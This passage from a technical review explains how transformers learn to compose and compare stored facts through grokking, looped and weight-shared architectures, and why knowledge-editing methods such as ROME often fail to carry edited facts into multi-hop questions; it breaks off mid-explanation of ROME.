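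Let *A* be the number of atomic facts and φ the number of inferred facts per in-distribution atomic fact. The memorizing circuit stores every atomic and every inferred fact in the training set. The generalizing circuit stores the atomic facts in the lower layers and, in the upper layers, a second copy of those that serve as second hops. With 95% of the atomic facts in distribution, the numbers of stored facts are

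*N*(memorizing) = *A* + 0.95φ*A*

*N*(generalizing) ≤ 2*A*

In the main run, *A* is 40,000 and φ is 7.2. Memorizing therefore takes about 314,000 stored facts and generalizing at most 80,000.

Weight decay turns this difference into pressure on the weights. At each step, the optimizer shrinks all the weights slightly, in addition to the change that the gradient calls for:

*W* ← (1 − ηλ)*W* − η*G*

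Here *G* is the optimizer's adjusted gradient, η the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. With the values that Wang and colleagues used, ηλ is 0.00001. Without reinforcement from the gradient, a weight would lose about 13% of its size in 14,000 steps and more than 99.9% in 700,000. These figures are only a rough guide to the time scale, because the gradient keeps reinforcing a memorized association as long as the model depends on it. Once the generalizing circuit produces some of the answers, this reinforcement weakens and the decay can remove more of the memorized associations. Wang and colleagues also expect gradient descent to favour simpler solutions to some extent even without weight decay.

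Three predictions follow from the argument, and the experiments agree with all of them. One is that a higher ratio should speed up generalization, because there is more to memorize while the generalizing circuit still needs at most two copies of each fact. With a ratio of 18, accuracy on unseen combinations reached 96.7% before the model had finished fitting its training data, so there was almost no delay in generalization. At that ratio, however, the training set contained about 95% of all possible combinations, which left few for the model to infer.

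Adding more entities at the same ratio should make no difference, since *A* cancels out:

*N*(memorizing) / *N*(generalizing) ≥ (1 + 0.95φ) / 2

When Wang and colleagues varied the number of entities but kept the ratio of inferred to atomic facts at 9.0, the model needed about the same number of passes through the data to go from fitting the training set to generalizing. This counts against earlier proposals that grokking begins once the training set exceeds a critical size. In these experiments, the ratio mattered instead. The researchers also confirmed the third prediction, that stronger weight decay speeds up grokking.

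Counting the facts a circuit stores is a crude measure of its efficiency, and it can't predict how many steps grokking will take. The generalizing circuit stores fewer facts at any ratio above about 1.05, yet the speed of grokking keeps changing at much higher ratios. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that, at least in transformers whose layers share weights, grokking gradually connects more facts to a path that forms early, rather than suddenly changing the model's method.

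### Why a fact needs a second copy

The same account explains the failure on out-of-distribution facts. Suppose the model sees "Lennon, spouse, Ono" only on its own during training. The lower layers can answer "Lennon, spouse" by themselves, so nothing in training requires a copy of the fact in the upper layers, and weight decay penalizes an unused copy. When the query is "Imagine, performer, spouse", the model finds Lennon by layer 5. The fact about his spouse is stored only in lower layers, which the forward pass has already gone through, so the model can't retrieve it.

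Wang and colleagues checked part of this directly and found that, in the failed queries, the two layer 5 vectors represented the right bridge and the right second relation, so the failure had to come from how the upper layers used them. They attribute it to the standard transformer's inability to use the same stored facts at different depths. The model could compose out-of-distribution facts when its lower and upper halves shared weights. It did not need this change to compare two facts, which it can look up in parallel.

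In their test, however, both hops were out of distribution. If the account is right, an out-of-distribution fact should still work as the first hop, because the lower layers store it like any other. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested the four possible combinations separately, with the same kind of model and data:

| First fact | Second fact | Result on unseen combinations |
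|---|---|---|
| In distribution | In distribution | Correct after grokking |
| Out of distribution | In distribution | Mostly correct after much longer training |
| In distribution | Out of distribution | No generalization |
| Out of distribution | Out of distribution | No generalization |

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in a run of 3.5 million steps, with over 80% accuracy when only the first fact was out of distribution.

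Ye and colleagues also removed selected in-distribution facts from the second position in every training query. Training still included these facts on their own and as first hops, but the model could not use them as second hops in the test. Its accuracy on other queries did not fall. The facts that appeared most often as second hops in training were the first the model learned to use that way.

This suggests another reason why the ratio of inferred to atomic facts matters. In each pass through the training data, each in-distribution fact serves as a second hop about seven times on average at a ratio of 7.2, and 18 times at a ratio of 18. A higher ratio trains the upper layers more often on each fact and also makes memorization less efficient, and the experiments do not separate the two effects.

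The model learned to compose in-distribution facts even when Ye and colleagues trained it only on two-hop queries, with no atomic facts. Adding the in-distribution atomic facts made it generalize much sooner. The model can apparently infer from the answers two queries have in common that they share a bridge.

### A readable bridge is not always a usable one

The two-copy account doesn't explain why the model took much longer to learn to answer queries with an out-of-distribution first hop than to answer other queries. If the lower layers store all the atomic facts, it should have learned to answer them all at the same time. To find out why, Ye and colleagues examined the form of the bridge vector.

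They first tested what this vector represents by moving it from one query to another. Suppose they take the vector for Lennon from "Imagine, performer, spouse" and insert it into "Thriller, singer, birthplace" at the same position and layer. The patch counts as successful only if the model answers "Liverpool", Lennon's birthplace. A change that only disrupted the model would be very unlikely to produce this answer, so the test is stricter than causal tracing. The patch worked mainly at the first relation's position in the middle layers, which is consistent with the circuit Wang and colleagues had found. It almost never worked before the model began to generalize.

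The logit lens was misleading by comparison. Before the model could answer unseen combinations, the researchers could use the lens to read the right bridge for 92.1% of in-distribution first hops. Later, when the model could compose in-distribution facts but failed if the first one was out of distribution, they could read the bridge with the lens in 81.3% of these out-of-distribution cases. When they instead moved the vector into another query and let the model's remaining layers process it, they could read the bridge in 98.6% of them. So an entity's name can be present in a vector well before the model can use that vector for a second lookup. The same may be true of the failed questions in which Biran and colleagues could read the bridge.

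Ye and colleagues trained a model without the in-distribution atomic facts and checked during training whether it could still name their tail entities. It could name some at first, but lost this ability while its accuracy on unseen two-hop queries kept rising. This suggests that the model had come to represent the bridge in a form that its output matrix could not translate into a name.

The similarity between the model's vectors for the same bridge across queries was a better guide. Ye and colleagues measured it by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Vectors for the same in-distribution bridge grew more alike as the model learned to combine in-distribution facts. Vectors from out-of-distribution first hops became similar to them later, just as accuracy on those queries began to rise.

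This is a correlation, but Zhang and colleagues added causal evidence. They replaced the bridge vector in a trained query with a vector for the same entity from a different atomic fact. Early in training, this swap usually made the model answer incorrectly. Later, the model still answered correctly if the replacement came from an in-distribution fact, and after more training it also did so if the replacement came from an out-of-distribution fact. These improvements coincided with the two stages of generalization.

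Out-of-distribution facts seem to need in-distribution facts to align their vectors. When Ye and colleagues varied the share of in-distribution facts, the model learned to use out-of-distribution first hops at 80%, but not at 50% or 30%. It also failed when they removed the in-distribution atomic facts and kept only the out-of-distribution ones alongside the two-hop queries. They conclude that the success with out-of-distribution first hops is illusory, because it depends on a similarity that other facts have created. Their results do show that the ability depends on the surrounding data, but calling it illusory seems too harsh, because the model answers questions that no training text answered and does so through the right bridge entity.

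To combine two facts, the model must learn the second lookup as well as form similar vectors for each bridge. In small models, the two developed together. When Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the same data, the vectors for each bridge became similar before the model became accurate on in-distribution combinations. The larger model also learned to use out-of-distribution first hops, but its accuracy on them fluctuated widely.

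With three hops, only the first fact could be out of distribution. The second bridge entity appeared at layer 6, one position later and one layer higher than the first. Each extra hop therefore needs layers above those used for the previous hop. Yao and colleagues found that the number of layers a model needs grows in proportion to the number of hops, while the amount of training data grows exponentially.

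### Supplying the missing copy

If unseen second hops fail because the upper layers lack a usable copy of the fact, adding a copy there should fix them. Zhang and colleagues ran two tests of their view that training on single facts mainly teaches the upper layers to output an entity that has already been retrieved. For single facts, one matrix could predict the final vector almost perfectly from the layer 5 vector, so the upper layers had little left to do. The prediction was much less accurate for two-hop queries.

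They also blocked attention to the previous token in three neighbouring layers at a time. For single facts, this reduced accuracy when applied to the lower layers but had very little effect in layers 6 to 8. For two-hop queries, blocking the lower layers had little effect, while blocking layers 6 to 8 reduced accuracy to nearly zero. So the upper layers perform a lookup only in two-hop queries.

Zhang and colleagues then trained layers 6 to 8 on the out-of-distribution facts directly. For "Lennon, spouse, Ono", they fed layer 6 the internal vectors that represent Lennon and "spouse" in two-hop queries, and trained the upper layers to produce "Ono". They alternated this with ordinary training to preserve the model's other abilities. The training included no new two-hop examples, but the model's accuracy on out-of-distribution second hops improved substantially after 7,750 steps, a tiny fraction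 of the original run. This is the most direct support so far for the two-copy account.

The form of the input also mattered. When Zhang and colleagues instead fed the model's ordinary input vectors for all the atomic facts into layer 5, accuracy rose to nearly 100% when only the second fact was out of distribution, but fell from over 80% to about 6% when only the first fact was. It was about 4% when both were. They suspect that training the upper layers on the same facts in two different forms interfered with the similarity between bridge vectors.

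Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, achieved something similar by changing only the training texts. They showed the model each atomic fact both in its usual form and with a meaningless placeholder in front, as in "placeholder, Lennon, spouse, Ono". This puts "Lennon" where the bridge vector forms in a two-hop query, and "spouse" where the second relation appears. With these extra texts, a standard eight-layer transformer learned to combine two out-of-distribution facts perfectly, again long after it had fitted its data. Without them, its accuracy stayed near zero.

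The complete success came in a smaller world with 200 entities, 20 relations and a ratio of 12.6, where every entity has all 20 relations. In the original world, each entity has only a tenth of the relations. With 2,000 entities and 200 relations, accuracy on out-of-distribution facts rose but was still incomplete when training ended. Venuto and Venuto expect that more training steps would make generalization complete, but they lacked the computing power to test this.

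They also took away parts of the new training data one at a time:

| Change to the training data | Accuracy on out-of-distribution combinations |
|---|---|
| Placeholder form for out-of-distribution facts only | No generalization |
| Placeholder form for all in-distribution facts and some out-of-distribution ones | Partial in the small world, none in the large one |
| Placeholder form for all facts, but no two-hop queries | None, and none on in-distribution combinations either |

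The model therefore needed to see in-distribution facts both in the placeholder form and in real compositions, in addition to seeing the out-of-distribution fact in the right position. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the in-distribution facts connect the placeholder form to the second lookup. This might happen because the upper layers already hold copies of these facts for two-hop queries, and reusing those copies may be the most efficient way to answer the placeholder queries. The model would then store out-of-distribution facts seen in the same form in the upper layers too. Venuto and Venuto measured accuracy but did not trace the circuit, so this explanation remains a guess.

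Both repairs qualify earlier conclusions. Ye and colleagues concluded that a model can use a fact as the second hop of a query only if the fact appeared in that role during training. A suitable substitute for that exposure is evidently enough, at least in small models. The standard architecture explains why the model needs a second copy, but it cannot be the whole reason for the failure that Wang and colleagues observed.

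Another proposal, from Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, is to link the two lookups by adding training examples that map each bridge entity to itself, such as "Lennon, Lennon". They point out that nothing in a simple two-hop task requires the model to treat Lennon as an output and Lennon as an input as the same thing. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that, in a highly simplified model, two-hop reasoning fails without such examples. The examples align the vectors for the two roles, which otherwise stay almost at right angles.

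It is less clear that these examples produce composition in a realistic setting. According to Venuto and Venuto, Lin and colleagues attribute the effect to a direct shortcut from the head entity to the answer, and their results got worse as they added relations. When Venuto and Venuto tried an adapted version with 20 relations at each hop and no two-hop training queries, accuracy stayed at zero on every unseen combination.

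### The ratio in ordinary text

How far these results apply to large language models depends partly on how often ordinary texts state inferences as well as the facts behind them. Ye and colleagues think their high ratio is realistic because texts probably contain more chains of connected facts than isolated ones, but they give no count. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports the opposite, that natural texts often connect too few facts to trigger grokking. Adding synthetic inferences can raise the ratio enough for grokking to occur. Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci did this in *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) with a set of multi-hop questions based on Wikipedia. They use "out-of-distribution" to mean new combinations of entities and relations, so success on their test would not contradict the score of zero that Wang and colleagues found for facts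 never trained in any composition.

The dependence on exposure seems to extend to natural language. In the biography experiments by Karmim and colleagues, the failure with people absent from two-hop statements persisted even at 97% accuracy on single facts. Developers usually fine-tune models on new facts in isolation, so those facts are also absent from two-hop statements. However, the model in the mayor experiment by Feng and colleagues could use new facts as second hops, so extensive pretraining may reduce the need for this exposure.

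The survey describes evidence that different domains move from memorization to generalization at different times during large-scale pretraining. A model could then have a working second lookup for countries and their presidents but not for singers and their mothers. This would fit the large differences between question types that Yang and colleagues found in Llama 2.

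## Comparison circuits, shared layers and facts never seen in composition

A transformer uses the same weights at every token position but different weights in every layer. A model can therefore use a fact stored in layer 3 at any token in the prompt, but only while that token's vector is passing through layer 3. The grokked composition circuit finds the bridge entity after those lower layers, so it needs a second copy of the next fact in a higher layer. If this account is right, a model's ability to use a fact that never appeared in a trained inference should depend on whether the layers that need the fact can reach a stored copy.

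### Comparing two stored facts

Some questions need two facts that a model can look up at the same time. To decide whether Ann is older than Bob, it can look up both ages and then compare them. Wang and colleagues tested this in a second artificial world, with 1,000 entities, 20 attributes and 20 ordered values. Every entity has a random value for every attribute, which makes 20,000 atomic facts such as "Ann, age, 14". A comparison names the attribute and then the two entities, as in "age, Ann, Bob". The model must complete it with one of three labels, which for age are "younger", "contemporary" and "older".

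The researchers made 10% of the atomic facts out-of-distribution. The main run included 7.2 comparisons for each in-distribution fact, or about 130,000 in total, which was less than 1% of all possible comparisons. As with composition, the model learned to answer unseen comparisons only long after fitting its training data. It also learned to compare two out-of-distribution facts, whereas its accuracy at composing two such facts had stayed at zero.

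The logit lens and causal tracing show that by layer 5, the vector at each entity represents that entity's value. Meanwhile, the vector at the attribute comes to represent the three possible labels, which the researchers could read there at layer 7. Layers 5 to 8 compare the two values at the last position and select a label. After grokking, the layer 5 vector at the second entity did not depend on the first entity, so the model retrieves the two values in parallel.

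Both lookups happen in the lower layers, where the model stores the atomic facts anyway. One copy is enough, because the same weights process "Ann" and "Bob". With *A* for the number of atomic facts and φ for the ratio of trained comparisons to in-distribution facts, the numbers of stored facts are roughly

*N*(memorizing) = *A* + 0.9φ*A*

*N*(generalizing) = *A*

In the main run, this means that memorizing requires about 150,000 stored facts and generalizing requires 20,000. The generalizing circuit also has to store the order of the values, but 20 values form only 400 pairs. An out-of-distribution fact is stored in the same place as any other, so the comparing layers can use it even though they never did in training. Wang and colleagues infer this from the circuit and did not search the weights for further copies.

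The model still had to learn a new form of retrieval, because the entity comes before the attribute in an atomic fact but after it in a comparison. This may be why the values became readable at the entities only gradually during grokking, whereas the bridge entity in the composition task was readable from the start. The model learned this form of retrieval from in-distribution comparisons, and it evidently worked for the other facts too.

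### Inferring values that training never stated

In a harder version of the task, Wang and colleagues removed the out-of-distribution values from training and supplied only some comparisons that involved them. Suppose the training data state that Ann is older than Bea, that Bea is 14, that Carl is 9 and that Carl is older than Dan. Ann must then be older than Dan, although the data give neither age. The test used only questions like this, where any proof must use two other entities with known values, here Bea and Carl. The search space is large, because each entity in a question appears in more than 50 training facts on average, and each entity that links them appears in more than 900.

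The grokked transformer answered 99.3% of these questions correctly, apparently without searching through chains of comparisons. When the researchers asked it for the missing values directly, most of its answers were correct. It had inferred the values from the comparisons during training and used them in the same parallel circuit as before.

A simple calculation shows why this is possible. The training data contain about 54 comparisons for each missing value. With 20 equally likely values, the chance that at least one of these comparisons has the label "equal" is

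1 − 0.95⁵⁴ ≈ 0.94

One such comparison with a known value is enough to determine the missing value, and the others narrow the range. Storing a single value also takes far less capacity than storing 54 comparisons. This is a clear case of inductive out-of-context reasoning, which Evans includes in his definition, because the model inferred an atomic fact from its consequences.

Wang and colleagues also put the facts into the prompts of GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored between 11.3% and 37.3%, where guessing gives 33.3%. Gemini scored lowest when it wrote out its reasoning, often because it concluded that the answer could not be determined. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are no guide to what current models can do. The comparison with the small transformer was also uneven, because the transformer had trained at length on the same facts and could do nothing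 else.

### Letting both hops use the same weights

For composition, parallel lookup is not an option, because the model needs the bridge entity before it can begin the second lookup. But the upper layers could reuse the lower layers' weights. If *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the lower and upper halves of an ordinary network and *x* is the input, the two designs compute

ordinary: *f*₂(*f*₁(*x*))

shared: *f*(*f*(*x*))

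When Wang and colleagues made a model's first four layers share weights with its last four, the model learned to compose out-of-distribution facts, though much later than in-distribution ones. Sharing weights makes any fact stored in those layers available to both hops of the composition.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, studied this design in more detail with the same numbers of entities, relations and training facts. They passed the input through a stack of four layers one, two, four or eight times. Models that reuse layers this way are called looped or recurrent-depth transformers. An epoch in the table is one pass through the training data.

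| Layers | Passes through the layers | Composition of out-of-distribution facts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | None |
| 8 | 1 | None |
| 4 | 2 | Learned after about 7,000 epochs |
| 4 | 4 | Learned after about 2,000 epochs |

The first row has as many weights as the looped models, and the second has the same effective depth as the model with two passes. So neither the smaller number of weights nor the extra computation explains the success by itself. The eight-layer model found the right bridge entity for out-of-distribution queries but failed at the second hop, as the two-copy account predicts.

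Looping also let models read their stored facts many times in a row. In a smaller world with 200 entities and 10 relations, Kohli and colleagues introduced longer chains one hop at a time. The model needed over 1.3 million steps to learn chains of up to four hops, but few additional steps to reach 19. Models trained on at most 12 hops could answer questions with up to 19 if they made more passes at test time than in training. Too many passes made the answers worse, because the correct answer's lead over the runner-up peaked and then shrank. All the facts in these longer chains were in-distribution, so this experiment tests whether models can use stored facts repeatedly, not whether they can access facts that training never composed.

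In both studies, looped models learned to combine out-of-distribution facts much later than in-distribution facts, which suggests that access is not the only obstacle. Kohli and colleagues describe three stages. The model first memorizes its training data, then generalizes to new combinations of in-distribution facts, and learns to combine out-of-distribution facts only after its accuracy on those new combinations is nearly perfect.

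### When the second pass can reach the fact but still fails

The delay may occur because the bridge entity has the wrong form. On the first pass, the layers receive a token's embedding, the fixed vector that represents it as an input, but on the second they receive the vector the first pass produced. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) showed that this difference can prevent a looped model from using a fact it has stored.

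Their test was stricter than the one Kohli and colleagues used. They built two separate worlds, each with 500 entities and 5,000 atomic facts, using the same 50 relations. They trained on all the atomic facts, but the 10,000 two-hop training questions came only from the first world, so no entity from the second world served as a bridge in training. In the original world, by contrast, an entity that appears in an out-of-distribution fact can also serve as a bridge between in-distribution facts.

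With two passes, a looped transformer learned all its training data but correctly answered only 71.1% of new two-hop questions about the first world and 8.3% about the second. The first pass alone correctly answered every atomic question, so the facts were available to both passes. In both worlds, the bridge entity could be read from the first pass's output with a probability of almost 1. But the cosine similarity between the output vector for the bridge entity and that entity's embedding was only 0.33 in the first world and 0.27 in the second.

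Fu and colleagues then moved the vector towards the embedding between the two passes, without any further training:

*h* ← (1 − α)*h* + α·norm(*e*)

Here *h* is the vector at the first relation, *e* is the embedding of the token the model ranks first there, and α sets the strength of the change. Accuracy in the second world rose from 8.3% to 25.9% with α at 0.1, and accuracy in both worlds was close to 100% with α at about 0.5. The intervention added no new information, since the model had already identified the bridge. This strongly supports the hypothesis of Balesni and colleagues that a vector that works as an output may not work as the input to another lookup.

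DiscoLoop builds the same correction into the network. After each pass except the last, it converts the model's predictions back into an input and adds this to the vector:

*h* ← *h* + α·norm(Σᵥ *p*ᵥ*e*ᵥ)

The sum is an average of all token embeddings, weighted by the probability *p*ᵥ that the model gives each token *v*. If the model is nearly certain of "Lennon", the added vector is nearly the embedding of "Lennon". A written chain of thought similarly converts the bridge entity into an input token, but DiscoLoop does its conversion inside the forward pass and also keeps the original vector.

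The new design was almost perfectly accurate in both worlds. On a version with English sentences such as "Finley's teacher's wife is Charlie", it reached nearly 100% in the first world and about 95% in the second, while the ordinary looped model still failed in the second. An ordinary transformer with the same amount of computation but no shared weights scored about 0% in the second world.

The training curves also suggest why looping discourages memorization. Early on, the looped models could answer the trained two-hop questions after a single pass, which means they had memorized the answers. Later this ability collapsed, just as accuracy on new questions rose, because the models were now composing the facts in the second pass. The change was earlier and sharper in DiscoLoop.

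### How new facts join an existing circuit

He and colleagues followed the same process over a longer training run and then tested whether the finished circuit could incorporate new facts. They used a transformer with shared weights and the 40,000-fact world from the composition experiments, with 18 inferred facts for each in-distribution fact. They counted a bridge as found if the logit lens showed the right entity in an intermediate layer.

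On out-of-distribution queries, training went through three stages:

1. After about 100,000 steps, the model had fitted its training data.
2. Over the next 200,000 steps, it came to represent the right bridge entity for queries it could not yet answer.
3. It then gradually learned to use this bridge to find the answer, and its performance became stable after about a million steps.

The second stage again shows that finding the bridge is not enough. Most of the training time went into making the second lookup work.

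He and colleagues then tried to shorten this process by adding training queries. In one run, they paired every out-of-distribution fact from the test with in-distribution facts, keeping it in the same hop, first or second, as in the test. They left out the test queries themselves, in which both facts were out-of-distribution. Within 300,000 steps, every correct answer to a test query went through the right bridge. The long third stage is therefore unnecessary if the training data show how each fact functions in a composition. But this is a different kind of generalization from that in the original run, because the model has now seen these facts in compositions as well as alone.

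In another run, He and colleagues added only the queries that used an out-of-distribution fact as the second hop. Accuracy on the test queries rose late in training, which looks like grokking, but the logit lens did not show the right bridge when the model answered. They call this fake grokking and do not identify what the model did instead. Ye and colleagues found that a model can represent the bridge in a form that its output matrix can't translate into a name, so the bridge may have been present even though the logit lens didn't show it. The next experiment is better evidence that this model worked differently.

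To test transfer, the researchers added 2,000 new atomic facts about existing entities. They fine-tuned each model on these facts, 8,000 old facts, and the compositions that followed from the old facts alone, so no new fact appeared in a composition during training.

| Two-hop queries in the original training with out-of-distribution facts | Bridge readable in test queries | Use of the new facts in composition |
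|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Works as the first hop, fails as the second |
| As first and second hops | Yes | Works as the first hop, fails as the second |
| As second hops only | No | Fails |

When the first hop was a new fact and the second an old one, models with a readable bridge could often find the new bridge and answer at once. When the second hop was the new fact, they still found the bridge but could not get from it to the answer. Fine-tuned pretrained models have a similar but weaker asymmetry, since new facts about mayors were harder to use than new facts about where people live. He and colleagues conclude that even a mature circuit does not give a model a general ability to compose facts, and that new second hops need another long period of training or many more examples.

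The failure at the second hop is a problem for the simplest version of the two-copy account. In these models both hops use the same weights, so the second lookup should be able to retrieve a new fact as soon as the model can recall it. The DiscoLoop experiments suggest an explanation. Fine-tuning may store the new fact as a response to the entity's embedding, and the bridge vector may not resemble this embedding closely enough to trigger that response. Mixing in the embedding between passes would test this directly, but He and colleagues did not try it.

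### Training outputs to serve as inputs

The identity bridge addresses the same mismatch by adding training examples such as "Lennon, Lennon". *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* uses three separate sets of entities for heads, bridges and tails, and trains the model only on single facts and these identity examples, so every two-hop query is new to the model.

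Lin and colleagues first checked the fault with activation patching. They took the vector at "performer" in "Imagine, performer" and inserted it in place of "Lennon" in "Lennon, spouse". Without identity examples, the model never gave the right answer for facts that had not appeared in compositions during training.

With the identity examples, models with one first-hop relation answered nearly all the two-hop questions. Lin and colleagues explain this with a network so simple that it cannot make two lookups in sequence. It adds up a score from each token in the query:

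score(Ono) = *s*(Imagine, Ono) + *s*(performer, Ono) + *s*(spouse, Ono)

The network learns to predict two outputs from the token "Lennon": "Lennon" itself, from the identity example, and "Ono", from the fact about his spouse. It also learns to predict "Lennon" from "Imagine". Gradient descent tends to find weights with few independent patterns, so "Imagine" comes to share the pattern of "Lennon" and also makes "Ono" more likely. The relation "spouse" then shifts the prediction from bridge entities to tails. Without the identity examples, "Imagine" leads only to "Lennon" and "Lennon" only to "Ono", so the two tokens have no output in common. Lin and colleagues prove that, with one relation for each hop and many entities, this network succeeds with the identity examples and fails without them.

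The result is a direct association between the head and the tail, a shortcut that experiments on pretrained models try to exclude. It should become unreliable when one head entity leads to several tails. For example, a sum of separate scores can't always give the right answer for two songs whose answers swap when the first relation changes from "performer" to "producer". As the researchers increased the number of first-hop relations from one to nine, accuracy fell steadily in GPT-2 and in models built like Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma. GPT-2's accuracy fell at about the same rate as the simple network's, which suggests that it relied on a similar shortcut.

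Smaller initial weights or stronger weight decay restored much of the accuracy. They also brought the vector for "Imagine, performer" closer to the one for "Lennon", as expected if the model had begun to use a real bridge. So identity examples can make up for a missing connection between outputs and inputs, but they don't force a model to make two lookups.

Lin and colleagues argue that large language models use the same shortcut. They fine-tuned several models on single facts and then gave them prompts that left out the first relation, such as "the novel was born in the city of" instead of "the novel's author was born in the city of". For questions that the models had learned to answer, the probability of the author's birthplace rose even with the shortened prompt. This shows an association between the novel and the city, but the models may have filled in the missing word "author" and then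 made two lookups. The result also doesn't show that the models use this association to answer the full question.

### Adding inferences about real facts

Another remedy is to give an ordinary transformer more inferences to learn from. In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov and colleagues tried this on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. Its supporting facts outnumber its inferences by about two to one, while earlier work suggested that grokking needs at least 3.6 inferences per fact. They used a language model to generate more of both, going from 120 facts and 60 inferences to 1,000 and 8,000 for comparison questions, and from 200 and 100 to 800 and 5,000 for composition questions. They then trained an eight-layer GPT-2 from scratch for up to about 300,000 steps.

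| Task | New combinations, in-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Out-of-distribution, original data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 100% | 96% | 59% |
| Composition | 93% | 7% | 3% |

The abstract reports accuracy of up to 95–100%, but only the comparison task reached this level out of distribution. A typical question in that task was whether two places are in the same country, so guessing would be right about half the time. The results come from the best of three runs, and they were weaker when the facts appeared in full paragraphs instead of short entries such as "Paris, country, France".

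The split between the two tasks matches the circuits that Wang and colleagues found. Training on more inferences helps a model learn to compare values, and it can then compare any values it has stored. It also helps the model learn to compose the facts that appear in those inferences, but the upper layers still lack a usable copy of the facts that don't appear in them. Abramov and colleagues did not trace the circuits in their own models, so this explanation rests on the similarity of the results.

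It is also somewhat unclear how strict their test was, because they describe the experiment's queries as new combinations, which is a looser standard than their formal definition of an out-of-distribution query. If some of the facts had appeared in trained inferences, the 7% for composition would be even more disappointing.

### Looped language models

Developers have begun to build looping into language models trained on ordinary text. The Ouro models, for example, pass every token through their layers four times. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which introduced Ouro, reports that looped models generally learned an artificial set of multi-hop questions from fewer examples than ordinary models with the same number of weights. But looped models also do more computation for each token, so this comparison alone does not show that they needed fewer examples because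 of access to shared facts.

*Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) studies how Ouro models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights answer two-hop questions like "What color is in Bob's box?". After one pass, both models could answer nearly all the matching one-hop questions but failed on 42% and 35% of the two-hop ones. Later passes corrected many of these failures by changing the attention heads' queries, which help determine what information the heads retrieve from the prompt. When the researchers held these queries fixed, performance dropped more on two-hop questions than on questions that named the bridge.

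However, the facts in this experiment were in the prompt, where attention at any layer can read them. The experiment shows that a pretrained looped model can use the result of one lookup to direct the next, but it doesn't show that the model can do this with facts stored in its weights.

Fu and colleagues come closest to testing their remedy in ordinary pretraining. They trained models with 440 million weights on 20 billion tokens of web and mathematical text. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5 on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 49.3 for an ordinary looped model. The gain is small, and none of the benchmarks specifically tests whether a model can combine facts it learned separately.

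## Why inserted facts often fail to reach their consequences

Looped layers and extra training inferences help only if developers plan for them in advance. Knowledge editing is meant to change a fact in a finished model, usually by altering a small part of its weights. Suppose someone edits a model to change Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from the United States to Syria. The model now completes "Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of" with "Syria". It should also give the Syrian pound as the currency of his country of citizenship, but often it doesn't, even if it can name Syria's currency.

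### How far edits spread

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, measured how often such consequences follow. They edited models with recent facts from the database Wikidata and with false facts about random and popular entities. They counted only successful edits, and asked only questions that relied on facts the model got right before the edit. The table shows accuracy for GPT-2 XL, with examples based on an edit that gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. ROME and MEMIT rewrite MLP weights directly, while MEND trains a second network to turn gradients into edits.

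| Test | Example question | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | Who is Nicholas's sibling? | 26.5% | 29.0% | 39.1% |
| New fact as first hop | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 37.9% | 35.3% | 17.0% |
| New fact as second hop | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 37.7% | 39.1% | 13.6% |
| Fact that should not change | Who is Prince's mother? | 37.6% | 39.1% | 34.4% |

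The last row shows that the edits also damaged most of the nearby facts they should have left unchanged. Average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66% across models and methods, but the average includes easier tests. One of them uses another name for the same person, such as Prince Roger Nelson, and accuracy on it was always at least 86.8%.

When a ROME edit failed to produce the right consequence, the model gave its old answer in only 20.5% to 27% of the cases that Cohen and colleagues examined. In the rest, it avoided answering or gave a wrong or unrelated answer. So the edit usually changed the model's response without making it correct. Stating the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than ROME by more than 10 percentage points in GPT-NeoX and 29 in LLaMA. These models could often use the fact when it was available to attention in the prompt, so a lack of reasoning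 ability can't explain all the failures.

*MQuAKE* (2023) found a similar gap with multi-hop questions about real-world changes. In GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, every method except fine-tuning inserted the new facts almost perfectly, but accuracy on multi-hop questions fell well below that of the unedited model. Having the model write out its reasoning helped a lot, while inserting many facts at once lowered accuracy.

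Multi-hop questions remain a standard test for editing methods. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) uses MQuAKE to compare a newer editor, CHECK, with ROME and MEMIT on GPT-J and two models with seven billion weights. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests ROME on GPT-J with 240 questions that need the edited fact as the first hop and 359 that need it as the second. It scores the edited fact, the unedited fact and their combination separately, which helps show where an answer goes wrong. Much of the evidence therefore still comes from small, old models, but Shi found the same problem in Qwen2.5-7B, a newer model, after fine-tuning it on changed facts.

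Some of the expected consequences are also debatable. If DiCaprio became a Syrian citizen, he would presumably still speak English, yet researchers have used "Arabic" as the correct answer to the question of what language he speaks. The currency question is a fairer test because its answer follows directly from the edit.

### What a ROME edit writes

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. It treats the output matrix *W* of one MLP as a memory that maps an input vector, the key, to an output vector, the value. In the DiCaprio example, the edit takes three steps:

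1. The program runs the model on DiCaprio's name after 50 short random texts. It averages the MLP's neuron activations at the last token of the name to get the key *k*\*.
2. It searches for a value *v*\* that makes the model predict "Syria" after "Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of" when the MLP outputs it at that token. A penalty keeps the predictions after "Leonardo DiCaprio is a" close to the original ones, so that he remains an actor.
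3. It changes *W* so that *k*\* produces *v*\*, with as little effect as possible on other keys.

The last step has an exact solution:

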